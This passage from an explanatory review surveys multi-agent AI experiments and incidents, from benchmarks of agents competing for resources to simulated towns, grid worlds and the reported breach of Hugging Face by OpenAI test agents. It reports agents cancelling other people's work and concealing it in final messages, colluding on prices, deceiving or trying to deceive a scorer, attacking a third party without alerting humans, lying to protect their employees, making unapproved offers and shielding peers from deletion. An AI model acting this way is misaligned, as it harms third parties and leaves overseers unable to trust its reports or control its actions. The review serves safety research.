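The two scores differ because an agent can try to stop the first task and fail, or stop it without completing its own. It can also damage the first task by accident, which helps explain why preemption slightly exceeds deliberate interference for leases and locks. Elastic capacity probably caused the least harm because both tasks could continue, though more slowly.

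The rate of successful preemption ranged from 25.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2 percent for Qwen3.8-Max. In one run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for eight people and invite clients. The only suitable room was already booked for a team's regular meeting, so the agent cancelled that meeting, booked the room and reported only that it had arranged the client meeting.

Ignorance of the conflict explains only part of this interference. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs, and they interfered deliberately in 68.5 percent of those runs, compared with 36.1 percent of the rest. This difference doesn't show that recognition makes interference more likely, because an agent usually has to find the other task before it can stop it. But recognition clearly wasn't enough to make agents hold back. In 65.6 percent of the runs where the agent reported the conflict to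 the user, it interfered before the user could decide.

Asking agents, in one sentence, to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate of successful preemption by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2 percent. Authorising them, also in one sentence, to stop other processes raised it by about the same amount. In 31.9 percent of the runs with both deliberate interference and successful preemption, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Xie and colleagues call this "deceptive concealment", though an agent that writes a short success message may have left this out without meaning to deceive.

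Most combinations of case and condition had only one run, and the team describes the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen. The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models tested, although a manual check of 50 of its verdicts on interference found 98 percent correct. The first task is an ordinary program, so the failure occurs without a second agent. The fight over the Python program may therefore have started without any group effect, since each agent could already have been ready to interfere with other work.

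### Copies that make the same choice

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

An agent that asks more often can improve its chance of getting the next place in a queue, but when all the agents do this, they mostly get in each other's way. The incentive resembles the one in an overharvested orchard, except that a queue can recover as soon as the requests stop. Anthropic attributes the scale of the problem partly to the agents' similarity. When 30 agents running the same model began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. People would probably have chosen more varied names, and perhaps more varied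 ways of using a queue.

Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

In a market, similar behaviour helped the agents at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. Suppose three sellers pay 10 per item and 30 customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller. If all three charge 16, each sells ten items and earns 60. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 gets all 30 customers and earns 179.70, but only until its rivals respond. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards 10 and profits disappear.

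With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers competing fiercely can also end up charging identical prices, close to their costs. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far above 10 the matched prices stayed, which the company doesn't report. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence of collusion.

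### Working towards the same goal

Agents also have trouble working together when their interests don't conflict. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. The games were poor whichever model the agents ran on and however the experimenters organised the groups, even with one agent as chief executive. But how the agents shared the work varied by model. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files and proposed hundreds of changes, most of which never became part of the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively on shared files and still had a high acceptance rate.

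Splitting up worked better in a search for security flaws, where one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. Agents working independently found 21 in 6.5 million tokens. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its finds lay outside the parts of the code where the independent agents had to search. Within those parts, the two methods performed about equally. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods finds more than using either alone.

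Groups can also fail because they don't pool what their members know. Suppose four agents choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows one different fact in favour of Bea. Each agent alone has more reasons to hire Ann, but together they have more reasons to hire Bea. Anthropic tested each model in 400 episodes of tasks with this structure, in which groups discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 percent of episodes. Groups of the other models did worse than a coin toss, choosing correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of episodes.

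Solving such a task requires listening to a lone dissenter, which is dangerous if the dissenter is lying. Anthropic tested this by giving one agent reports from four scripted sources, one of which lied at a set rate. At higher rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Anthropic argues that making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical would fix one weakness and worsen the other. But its results suggest that both weaknesses can be reduced together, because Mythos 5 did best on both tests, apparently by judging better when to trust.

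These results also don't fit well with Anthropic's conclusion that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence, because Mythos 5 led in three of the tests. The older models' failures still matter to anyone who uses those models, and the price agreements show that people don't always want better coordination.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Most of these experiments last hours, but Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup, built a simulated town to watch agents for weeks. In *EMERGENCE WORLD*, ten agents with roles such as engineer, explorer and conflict mediator move between more than 40 places. They lose energy over time and must act to earn more. They also keep diaries and can pass proposals with 70 percent of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software lets the agents break them.

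The company ran five towns with the same roles and starting conditions. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of models.

| Town | Crimes | Days covered | Crimes per day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 | 46 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | About 4 | 46 | The town died out |
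| GPT-5 mini | 2 | Up to 7 | 0.3 | All the agents died |
| Mixed models | 352 | 15 | 23 | Seven agents died |

Gemini's town and Grok's had about the same number of crimes per day, but Gemini's total was almost four times as high because Grok's town ended sooner. GPT-5 mini's town was nearly free of crime because its agents did little, and they died after failing to do what they needed to survive. Crime in the mixed town levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left few to commit crimes, so it is weak evidence for the company's suggestion that a mixture of models may limit runaway escalation.

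Emergence AI is reporting on its own product, and every figure in the table comes from one run that it considered representative. The company ran each town "several times" and found the overall pattern consistent, but it does not say how many times or how much the numbers varied. We therefore can't tell from the table how often a town of Gemini agents would reach 683 crimes, or whether a different Grok town might last a week.

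The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but in the mixed one they turned to intimidation and theft. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours, although elsewhere it says that it makes no causal claims about the models. The Claude agents may have been imitating their neighbours, but they could also have been retaliating, or stealing because thieves had left them short of energy. In the apple orchard of Guo and colleagues, Claude agents stopped sparing apples once they noticed that other models took them, which required no change of values.

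Scripted neighbours would help separate these explanations. If Claude agents began stealing after only seeing others rob each other, imitation would be the likely cause. If they stole only after losing energy themselves, need or retaliation would be a better explanation. Returning the Claude agents to an all-Claude town would then show whether the change lasts.

The agents in the peaceful town may have approved proposals too readily. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent were in favour. The company regards this as rubber-stamping, and it resembles the behaviour of the groups whose members fail to share private facts. But the agents could have discussed the proposals beforehand and put forward only those with support, so the share of yes votes alone does not show that they suppressed disagreement.

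### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety research group Redwood Research.

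OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve that way, which its designers did not intend. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that a shared service for installing software also let them leave messages for each other. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

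Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the strings. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer they imagined. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

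The group became surprisingly organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents could claim a job, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. When one agent asked permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first dropped it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

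Information on the message board was a public good, like the clean river in Cleanup, but Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack joined in. An AI analysis of 100 agents who joined in the busiest hour labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer, 25 as having an assignment or a share of divided work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check these labels in detail.

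Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back on ethical grounds. None alerted a human, and agents considered doing so in only three to six records. The collusion began with agents that were already trying to cheat alone. They used the message board to combine many separate attempts into a project that the investigators believed no single agent of similar ability could have carried out.

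The investigation has important limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential details from their report, though the investigators say they explain any omission that is important to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and almost all the others ran on an unreleased one. The investigators acknowledge that their analysis agents made errors and may have described the participants too charitably.

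### Agents that gave up their own task

In November 2026, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) drew attention to cases in which agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. The report credits METR with documenting them, and its main example matches the August investigation by Wijk and colleagues, which describes several such cases:

- One agent volunteered for an experiment that could crash its own workspace. It never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the attempt.
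- A second agent promised to shut down the program it needed for its task, then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others, and it appears to have gone through with it.
- A third still had a very large budget when others urged it to end its run early. It hesitated, then agreed.
- Several agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the group after they had finished. This could disrupt their own scoring and could no longer help them.

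However, the agent that invented this last technique removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

Many of the agents thought they had already spoiled their score by seeing the secret string too early. The agent with the large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." By its own estimate, it gave up almost nothing, though it could probably have earned full marks by submitting the string. Because these agents were mistaken about the scorer, their choices are weak evidence that they would give up something they valued. It is harder to explain why other agents risked a score they still expected to earn.

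### Why would an agent lower its own score?

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns reward, so a habit of giving up reward is puzzling. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI trained the agents in groups that shared a reward. Suppose five agents each receive a reward equal to the number of correct answers in the group. If each works alone and has a 20 percent chance of answering correctly, the expected reward is 5 × 0.2 = 1. If one agent abandons its own answer to run an experiment that raises the others' chances to 40 percent, the expected reward is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Training would then strengthen the sacrifice, although with separate rewards that agent would lose its expected 0.2 and gain nothing. An agent trained this way might keep the habit in a test that scores each agent separately.

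OpenAI had used shared rewards before, in training agents to play the video game Dota 2. Each agent's reward combined its own reward with the team's average, and OpenAI set how much weight the average got. The post also quotes OpenAI's view that unsanctioned collaboration during training began as a generalisation from multi-agent training. That supports a link to such training, but it does not establish that the agents involved shared their rewards.

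A commenter on the post suggests that ordinary subagents might behave similarly. A subagent does part of a job under the direction of another agent, the orchestrator. OpenAI confirms that in a fraction of its samples, models can delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. If a subagent's reward depends on the orchestrator's success, it may learn to follow whatever instructions it finds, without working out whom they benefit. It could then obey requests on the message board in the same way. An objection in the post is that a subagent usually has no answer of its own to submit, so it never practises giving up a score.

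If agents learned from a shared reward, their willingness to sacrifice should depend on how much they expect the group to gain, whereas if they learned to obey as subagents, it should depend on instructions and pressure. The records contain both patterns. Some agents set up the reporting technique on their own initiative and described it as altruistic, and the agent that invented it weighed the benefit to the group against the risk to itself. Others gave in after repeated urging. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not determine which account was correct.

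Sociology researcher Or Rubin of Tel Aviv University offers three hypotheses, according to i24NEWS. Agents trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure, they may have learned stories of solidarity and self-sacrifice from human writing, and multi-agent training may have rewarded a group objective. The first two hypotheses could apply to almost any language model. A study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gives them some support. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that agents in that study tried to save other agents from deletion without being told to, even when this conflicted with their own task.

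Anthropic's agents cooperated less smoothly than OpenAI's, which the LessWrong post treats as evidence against a general explanation. But the experiments differed in almost everything, including the models and the tasks. Anthropic's fighting agents had incompatible goals, while most of OpenAI's shared the goal of finding a way to deceive the scorer. When Anthropic's agents all stood to gain from high prices, they cooperated almost immediately.

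Experimenters could distinguish between the explanations by giving an agent a good chance of completing its own task and then asking it to make a sacrifice. They would vary how many others stood to benefit, and whether they ordered the sacrifice or only described what the group needed. They could also compare versions of one model trained with individual rewards, with shared rewards, and on subagent tasks.

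According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI has begun training agents to stop when a task is broken or impossible. This would remove the reason many agents had for seeking out others. However, a peer could still ask an agent with a solvable task to give it up, and agents need separate training to respond correctly to that request.

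## What a grid-world result can show about deployed systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had real computers, a shared message board and a mistaken idea of how the scorer worked. A grid world has none of these. Researchers who want to learn about such systems from agents gathering apples need an argument that connects the two. Suppose agents in a grid world have done something harmful, such as firing at their rivals. The argument that deployed agents will do the same has four premises:

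1. The incentives in the grid world caused the behaviour, rather than its constants, the random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run) or the training settings.
2. The deployed setting has the same incentives.
3. The deployed agents respond to these incentives as the tested agents did.
4. The available actions, the number of agents and their diversity do not change the result.

Any of the four premises could be false even if the others are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. If a premise is false, the deployed system might still be dangerous, but the grid-world result would no longer be a good reason to think so.

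### Incentives or weak learning

Agents may play selfishly because they have not learned that another strategy would score higher. Willis and colleagues found such a case in Externality Mushrooms, a Melting Pot world where five agents eat coloured mushrooms. A red mushroom gives the eater 1 point. A green one gives 2 points split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. Agents that learned in the ordinary way appeared greedy, eating almost only red mushrooms.

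However, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gets a share of the points later, when others eat the new ones. Willis and colleagues found that agents generally do better by eating green mushrooms, even if they care only about their own points. The ordinary learners missed this because the extra points arrive many steps later. Other agents learned to value green mushrooms by training alone first, when each was worth the full 2 points, and then in gradually larger groups. The selfish play therefore came from the training method, although the rules seemed to reward it.

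Training settings can also change the outcome of a genuine dilemma. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents, all sharing one neural network, on a 30 × 30 lattice, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, so defecting always earned D more than cooperating. They varied how much the agents explored, or acted randomly, during training, then froze the network and tested every population with the same small amount of randomness. At D = 0.25, populations that had explored little cooperated fairly often, while those that had explored more cooperated far less. Each result is an average over 30 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

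The payoffs favour defection in all these populations, so they cannot explain why some cooperated and others did not. Weng and Lee blame the shared network, and report that the problem is milder when ten groups of agents each have their own network. This is weak evidence, because the groups cooperated much less to begin with. The paper sets the threshold for collapse at 55 percent cooperation for the single network and 15 percent for the groups.

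Constants raise a similar problem, because worlds with the same name can have very different rules. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* uses three maps called Cleanup. On the smallest, waste appears with probability 0.5 and apples stop growing once waste covers 40 percent of the river. On both of the others, the probability is 0.05 and the threshold is 99 percent. Under the paper's rules for Harvest, sparing the last apple in the five-cell patch described earlier would produce 100 new apples over 500 steps, five times as many as in the original Commons Harvest. Some researchers also change the reward. The Cleanup agents in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) received a small reward for cleaning, because without it they took much longer to learn to clean.

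It is reasonable to expect agents' behaviour to change when the payoffs change and persist when other settings change. A result need not hold for all constants, because the constants help create the incentives. The rate of regrowth, for example, determines how much the last apple is worth. For Coop Mining, a game in SocialJax, Guo and colleagues chose how fast two kinds of ore reappear so that agents would face a dilemma. Willis and colleagues checked the payoffs by drawing Schelling diagrams from trained policies, and confirmed that Commons Harvest and Cleanup are dilemmas under their settings. Externality Mushrooms failed the check, because total reward was highest when one agent "defected".

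Researchers also need enough runs to separate a real effect from luck. When Gallego had a language model improve programs for Cleanup, identical settings gave the worst-off agent a return of 295 on one set of five seeds and 100 on another. The model responded by testing on twelve seeds.

### Finding the same incentives outside the grid

Two situations with the same payoff table can require different predictions. Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but larger networks made agents more hostile in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a modeller must decide which of the two games a real situation resembles, as well as what the outcomes are worth.

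Suppose two delivery companies have agents that book bays at a shared loading dock. If the hard part is finding and cancelling the rival's bookings, the situation resembles Gathering, and more capable agents may do more harm. If the hard part is working out a timetable that suits both companies, it resembles Wolfpack, and more capable agents may cooperate more. Knowing the companies' profits would not be enough to tell which game the situation resembles.

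Deployed agents may also have no explicit payoffs. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company on Slack, where personal agents assign their employees to tasks. Alice and Carol must each take one of two places, one of which involves working with Bob. Private messages show that both women avoid Bob because of repeated harassment. Their agents have instructions only to handle the assignment, and another agent keeps asking what the real obstacle is. An agent cannot give an honest reason, keep the secret and get its employee the other place all at once.

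Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those made false or misleading claims, such as giving a scheduling problem as the reason. The agents found a motive in old messages rather than in a reward function, so an engineer who looked only for scores and rewards would have missed the motive.

An experimenter can still identify such a motive by removing it, which gives the same kind of evidence as changing one reward on a grid. In a follow-up, a colleague named George asked Alice for a meeting at a time that clashed with Bob's. Agents running on two of the models treated George's meeting as immovable and used it as an excuse to miss Bob's. When Taraz and colleagues removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, her agents asked George to reschedule or declined his time in 58 of 62 runs, and Alice worked with Bob in every run.

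The company in the experiment was harsher than many real ones. The designers told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else and removed the only other data scientist from the project. A real company could leave both options open, which would give an agent with the same motive an honest way to act on it.

### Models that know the game

Language models are trained on text about the dilemmas that researchers use to test them. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, and all three were at least as cooperative as a typical human player. A model could cooperate this much by repeating what people write about a famous game. If so, we could learn little from the result about how it would act in a conflict over disk space that isn't labelled as a game.

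The hidden rules of OpenHarvest partly address this objection, because an agent cannot remember which apples to pick if nobody has used those rules before. Guo and colleagues also randomised the patches and the agents' starting positions. But an agent can still recognise the general problem, because the prompt explains it. A stronger test would leave out the explanation and let agents discover the problem themselves, as learners trained from scratch must.

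Familiarity does not always make agents look better than they are. All the OpenHarvest teams emptied their orchards despite being told the basic rule, so we can rule out ignorance of it as the cause. The models may have known how to describe restraint but not how to coordinate it.

### The same game with another prompt

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, gave Google's Gemini Pro different instructions for the same game. Each agent bids for a share of a resource and pays its bid whatever it receives. With two agents that each value the whole resource at 2, agent 1 earns

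π₁ = 2x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁,

where x₁ and x₂ are the bids. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and earns 0.5, and neither gains by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. An agent could then raise its own bid to about 0.35 and earn about 1.2 in that round, so low bids are hard to sustain.

When prompted to consider only the current round, agents reached the equilibrium at 0.5 through repeated play. They reached the best joint result with another prompt, which explained that they would all benefit by lowering their bids together and advised them to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Yao and colleagues say that models tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that the game is not zero-sum. The experiment is weak evidence for this because the cooperative prompt described the strategy. With several rounds but no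 such advice, the agents were cautious and changed their bids very slowly.

Changing the story around a game can dramatically change a model's strategy even when the payoffs stay identical, according to earlier research cited in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025). In Trilemma, the instruction about confidentiality also had a very large effect. Without one, 71 percent of agents on open-weight models revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, compared with 29 percent under a moderate instruction and 1 percent under a strict one.

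A defender of these tests can reply that people also respond to instructions, and that this doesn't make experiments on people worthless. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, treat behaviour as the product of a model together with its memory, tools and surroundings. If that is right, experimenters should test the system a company will deploy, including its prompt. A result from a bare model in a grid world can suggest what to look for, but the company could change that result by adding a sentence to the prompt.

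### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify alignment tests and their exact purpose from transcripts. A map of apples drawn in text characters is probably even easier to recognise as artificial.

Researchers usually look for this suspicion in what a model writes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rarely, but warns that the count is only a lower bound because a model may suspect a test without saying so. Taraz and colleagues often saw agents raise the possibility. The difference may come from the models or from the settings, so a low count in one experiment doesn't imply a low count in another.

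The opposite mistake, taking a real deployment for a simulation, can be more dangerous. According to Taraz and colleagues, a report by the UK AI Security Institute describes agents that repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet and affecting real people. An agent that attacks on a grid because it thinks nothing is at stake could do the same in deployment if it makes this mistake there, so its belief that it was only playing a game is not enough reason to dismiss a harmful result.

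### Three harvesters or seven

Willis and colleagues increased the number of agents in Commons Harvest from one to seven. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, the agents quickly ate all the apples, so none could regrow. Tests that stopped at four agents would have missed this collapse.

The five-cell patch shows why the number of agents matters. An agent that takes the patch's last apple gains 1 point, but the group loses future apples worth about 3.9 points. If three agents would have shared those apples equally, each loses 1.3 points, so an agent that trusts the others should leave the last apple. With four agents, each loses just under 1 point, so an agent does slightly better by taking it. The experiment used different constants, so this calculation explains the direction of the change but not the exact number of agents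 at which it happened.

Adding agents can also change a game in ways unrelated to temptation. In Cleanup's default version, the river gets dirty faster than one agent can clean it. Willis and colleagues therefore scaled the growth of waste and apples to the number of agents. Without this correction, comparing small and large groups would have mixed the effect of group size with the effect of a harder task.

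Most experiments with language models use small groups of agents because each action requires a call to the model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) instead asks models to write strategies in advance, which software then runs in much larger groups. This can test whether a result holds as the group grows. But a prewritten strategy can respond only to what the model anticipated, so the method may miss behaviour that an agent would invent during play.

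### Populations of identical copies

Grid experiments often use the same model for every agent, which may exaggerate some failures. In Trilemma, all the agents in a run used one model, and most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither Alice's nor Carol's agent would yield. Two copies with the same instructions and nearly the same problem have little basis for deciding which should yield. Two different models might reach agreement more easily, or the one less likely to yield might get its way.

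Testing agents only with copies of themselves can also miss failures that appear with unfamiliar agents, as some did in Melting Pot's tests. A population of copies may therefore be a better model of a company that runs thousands of copies of its own agent, as with OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack, than of a market where many companies' agents trade.

Researchers can vary the diversity of a population of agents and measure its effect. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) introduces expected action variation, which estimates how much the policies in a population differ. The number of agents and differences in their training settings can both affect this estimate. It is useful because agents with different names may still behave almost identically.

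### Harms need an action

An agent in a grid world can choose only from its action set, and its choices can lead only to outcomes that the designer programmed. If Leibo and colleagues had left the beam out of Gathering, every agent they trained would have had an attack rate of zero, but this would not have been evidence that the agents were peaceful.

Designers also choose how much reward a harmful act takes from each agent. In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, a fine took far more reward from its target than from the agent that imposed it. If the reverse had been true, even envious agents would probably have fined others much less. The amount of punishment in a grid world therefore depends partly on these choices.

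Agents in a grid world can cause harm without an action designed for it, provided the rules allow it. They can ruin an orchard by walking and eating. In the version of Harvest described in *Gossip Agents* (2026), apples cannot regrow on a cell where an agent is standing, so an agent could also prevent regrowth by staying still. The designer may never have thought of this as an attack.

Giving agents only a few actions can exaggerate harm as well as hide it. *Gossip Agents* points out that the agents in Harvest saved their orchard by excluding rivals rather than by voluntary restraint. But they had no way to sign a contract or agree to divide the map, so force may have been the only solution available.

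Software gives agents many more options than their designers can list. In Trilemma, agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash offered favours that their employees had never approved, such as reviewing a colleague's work. Taraz and colleagues counted 81 such offers in the records of 120 agents, although the agents had only general tools for sending messages. They also describe a case from August 2026 in which a man on the waiting list for a gym class wanted a better place and turned to his agent for help. It cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured booking system. A grid-world version of the gym would have shown this danger only if its designer had already thought of the security hole.

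### Are minimal worlds too simple?

One critic objects that grid worlds provide the high-level objects people are supposed to value as ready-made symbols, such as "apple" and "other agent". In the real world, a learner has to build such concepts from much lower-level structure, and the critic thinks this structure is what allows values to be learned and generalised. An agent could therefore learn to protect every cell marked as food and still be unable to recognise food, or harm, elsewhere.

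Pihlakas, who uses grids to test limited needs and shared food, agrees that simulations need enough complexity, and thought many earlier safety problems left out essential objectives. But complexity adds confounding factors. An agent that fails in a rich world may have failed to perceive what was happening, or may have perceived it correctly and pursued the wrong goal. Rich simulations are also expensive, which would exclude researchers with little money. Pihlakas therefore prefers to start with worlds that are as simple as the question allows, and then add features such as messages, facial expressions and objects made of several parts. Pihlakas compares these simple worlds to books, which people learn from even though they too consist of symbols.

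The critic accepts that a small world can contain an interesting problem and that adding states does not in itself make a world better. The remaining disagreement is mainly about values. The critic worries that agents could game a small test more easily, and that such a test would miss many of the ways people are inconsistent or disagree with each other.

Commons Harvest can show how private rewards affect a shared stock of apples without realistically modelling how an agent recognises an apple, but it cannot show that an agent has learned to care about shared resources in general. Language models narrow the gap between the grid and other settings because they bring concepts from human writing. However, the grid still labels the shared resource for them, so it does not test whether they would recognise an unlabelled one, such as a company's computing budget.

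Richer worlds have the weakness that Pihlakas describes. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the data scientist Belinda Chiera comments on the simulated towns built by Emergence AI. She values long tests for revealing gradual changes in behaviour, but warns that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. She regards short, controlled tests and long, open ones as complementary. A researcher who sees an unexpected failure in a town could rebuild its suspected cause on a grid and change one thing at a time.

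### Four conclusions that need different evidence

Few people who cite a grid-world result need all four premises in full. How much they need depends on what they want to conclude.

| Conclusion | Did incentives cause it? | Must the incentives match? | Must the agents respond alike? | Actions, numbers and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure is possible | Not necessary | Some similar reason to act must exist | Some deployed agents must act on it | The harmful act must be possible |
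| A change in conditions raises or lowers the risk | Yes, for the condition in question | The same condition must vary | In the same direction | The direction must stay the same |
| One model is safer than another | Not necessary, but luck must not explain the gap | Closely enough to preserve the ranking | The ranking must stay the same | The ranking must stay the same |
| The failure will occur at a given rate | Yes, unless the test copies the deployed system | Closely | At the same rate | They must match, or the estimate must correct for them |

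A single grid-world run can refute a universal claim. If two agents that are each safe alone exhaust an orchard together, then agents that are safe alone are not always safe together. To show that a particular deployed system could fail in the same way, one must also show that its agents have some reason to cause the harm and some means of doing so. They do not need to have the same scores as the grid-world agents or cause the harm as often. Chiera treats the simulated towns as a way to explore what could happen rather than as a forecast.

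Claims about conditions need a controlled comparison. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether adding agents will strain a shared resource can learn something from Willis and colleagues, even if the deployed agents do a different task. But the effect must have the same direction in the grid world and the deployed system.

A ranking of models can still be right when the test is somewhat unrealistic. If a crude map makes two models equally clumsy, the safer one may still rank higher. But the ranking will be misleading if only one model recognises that it is being tested, or if the prompt suits one of them better. In Trilemma without a confidentiality instruction, between 8 and 17 of each open-weight model's 20 agents revealed the secret about Bob. With the strict instruction, no more than one agent per model did. A company that used the strict instruction would have little reason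 to prefer one of these models over another on that basis.

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns that large differences between random seeds can distort comparisons of learning algorithms. On one standard control task, the best settings found by an automatic tuning method did more than four times worse on new seeds. Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway, similarly told Live Science that there is a danger of reading too much into single runs of the simulated towns.

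A rate requires the most, including information that no grid can supply. If k stands for the kinds of situation an agent may meet, then

P(failure) = Σ P(situation k)·P(failure | situation k), summed over all k.

An experiment can estimate how agents behave in the situations it includes, but only records of actual use can show how common those situations are. Suppose agents attack in 50 percent of situations where resources are scarce and 2 percent of situations where they are plentiful. If resources are scarce in 1 percent of real situations, the overall attack rate is about 2.5 percent. If they are scarce in 20 percent, it is 11.6 percent. The agents are the same in both cases, so even a perfect test of them could not show which rate applies.

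### Scarcity and aggression

There is good evidence that incentives caused the aggression in Gathering, because Leibo and colleagues varied the supply of apples directly. But making apples plentiful again may not end aggression once agents have learned it, since the learners in Commons Harvest later used the beam when apples were less scarce.

Tests of language models support the idea that scarcity increases aggression. In the tests by Masumori and Ikegami, three of eight models attacked a starving neighbour under the standard prompt. The pairs were not also tested with plenty of food, so this result shows that aggression is possible under scarcity but is weak evidence that scarcity caused it. CLASHBENCH comes closer to that comparison, because its tasks ran smoothly when the resource was free. Its agents deliberately interfered about half as often as average when both tasks could continue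 more slowly, but those cases differed from the others in more than the severity of the shortage.

Some details of the Gathering result do not carry over. Larger networks attacked more in Gathering, but in Anthropic's experiment where agents fought over a Python program, the newer Mythos 5 made peace far more often than older models did. Those agents had no shortage of food or computing power, and fought because no single program could satisfy all their instructions. Scarcity is therefore one of several causes of aggression. The rates are also no guide to deployment, because they varied widely between models in CLASHBENCH.

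### Over-harvesting

Very different kinds of agent have over-harvested. Networks trained from scratch emptied Commons Harvest, GPT-4 agents emptied a version with six trees, and every team of 2026 models emptied OpenHarvest. The last result makes slow learning a much less plausible explanation.

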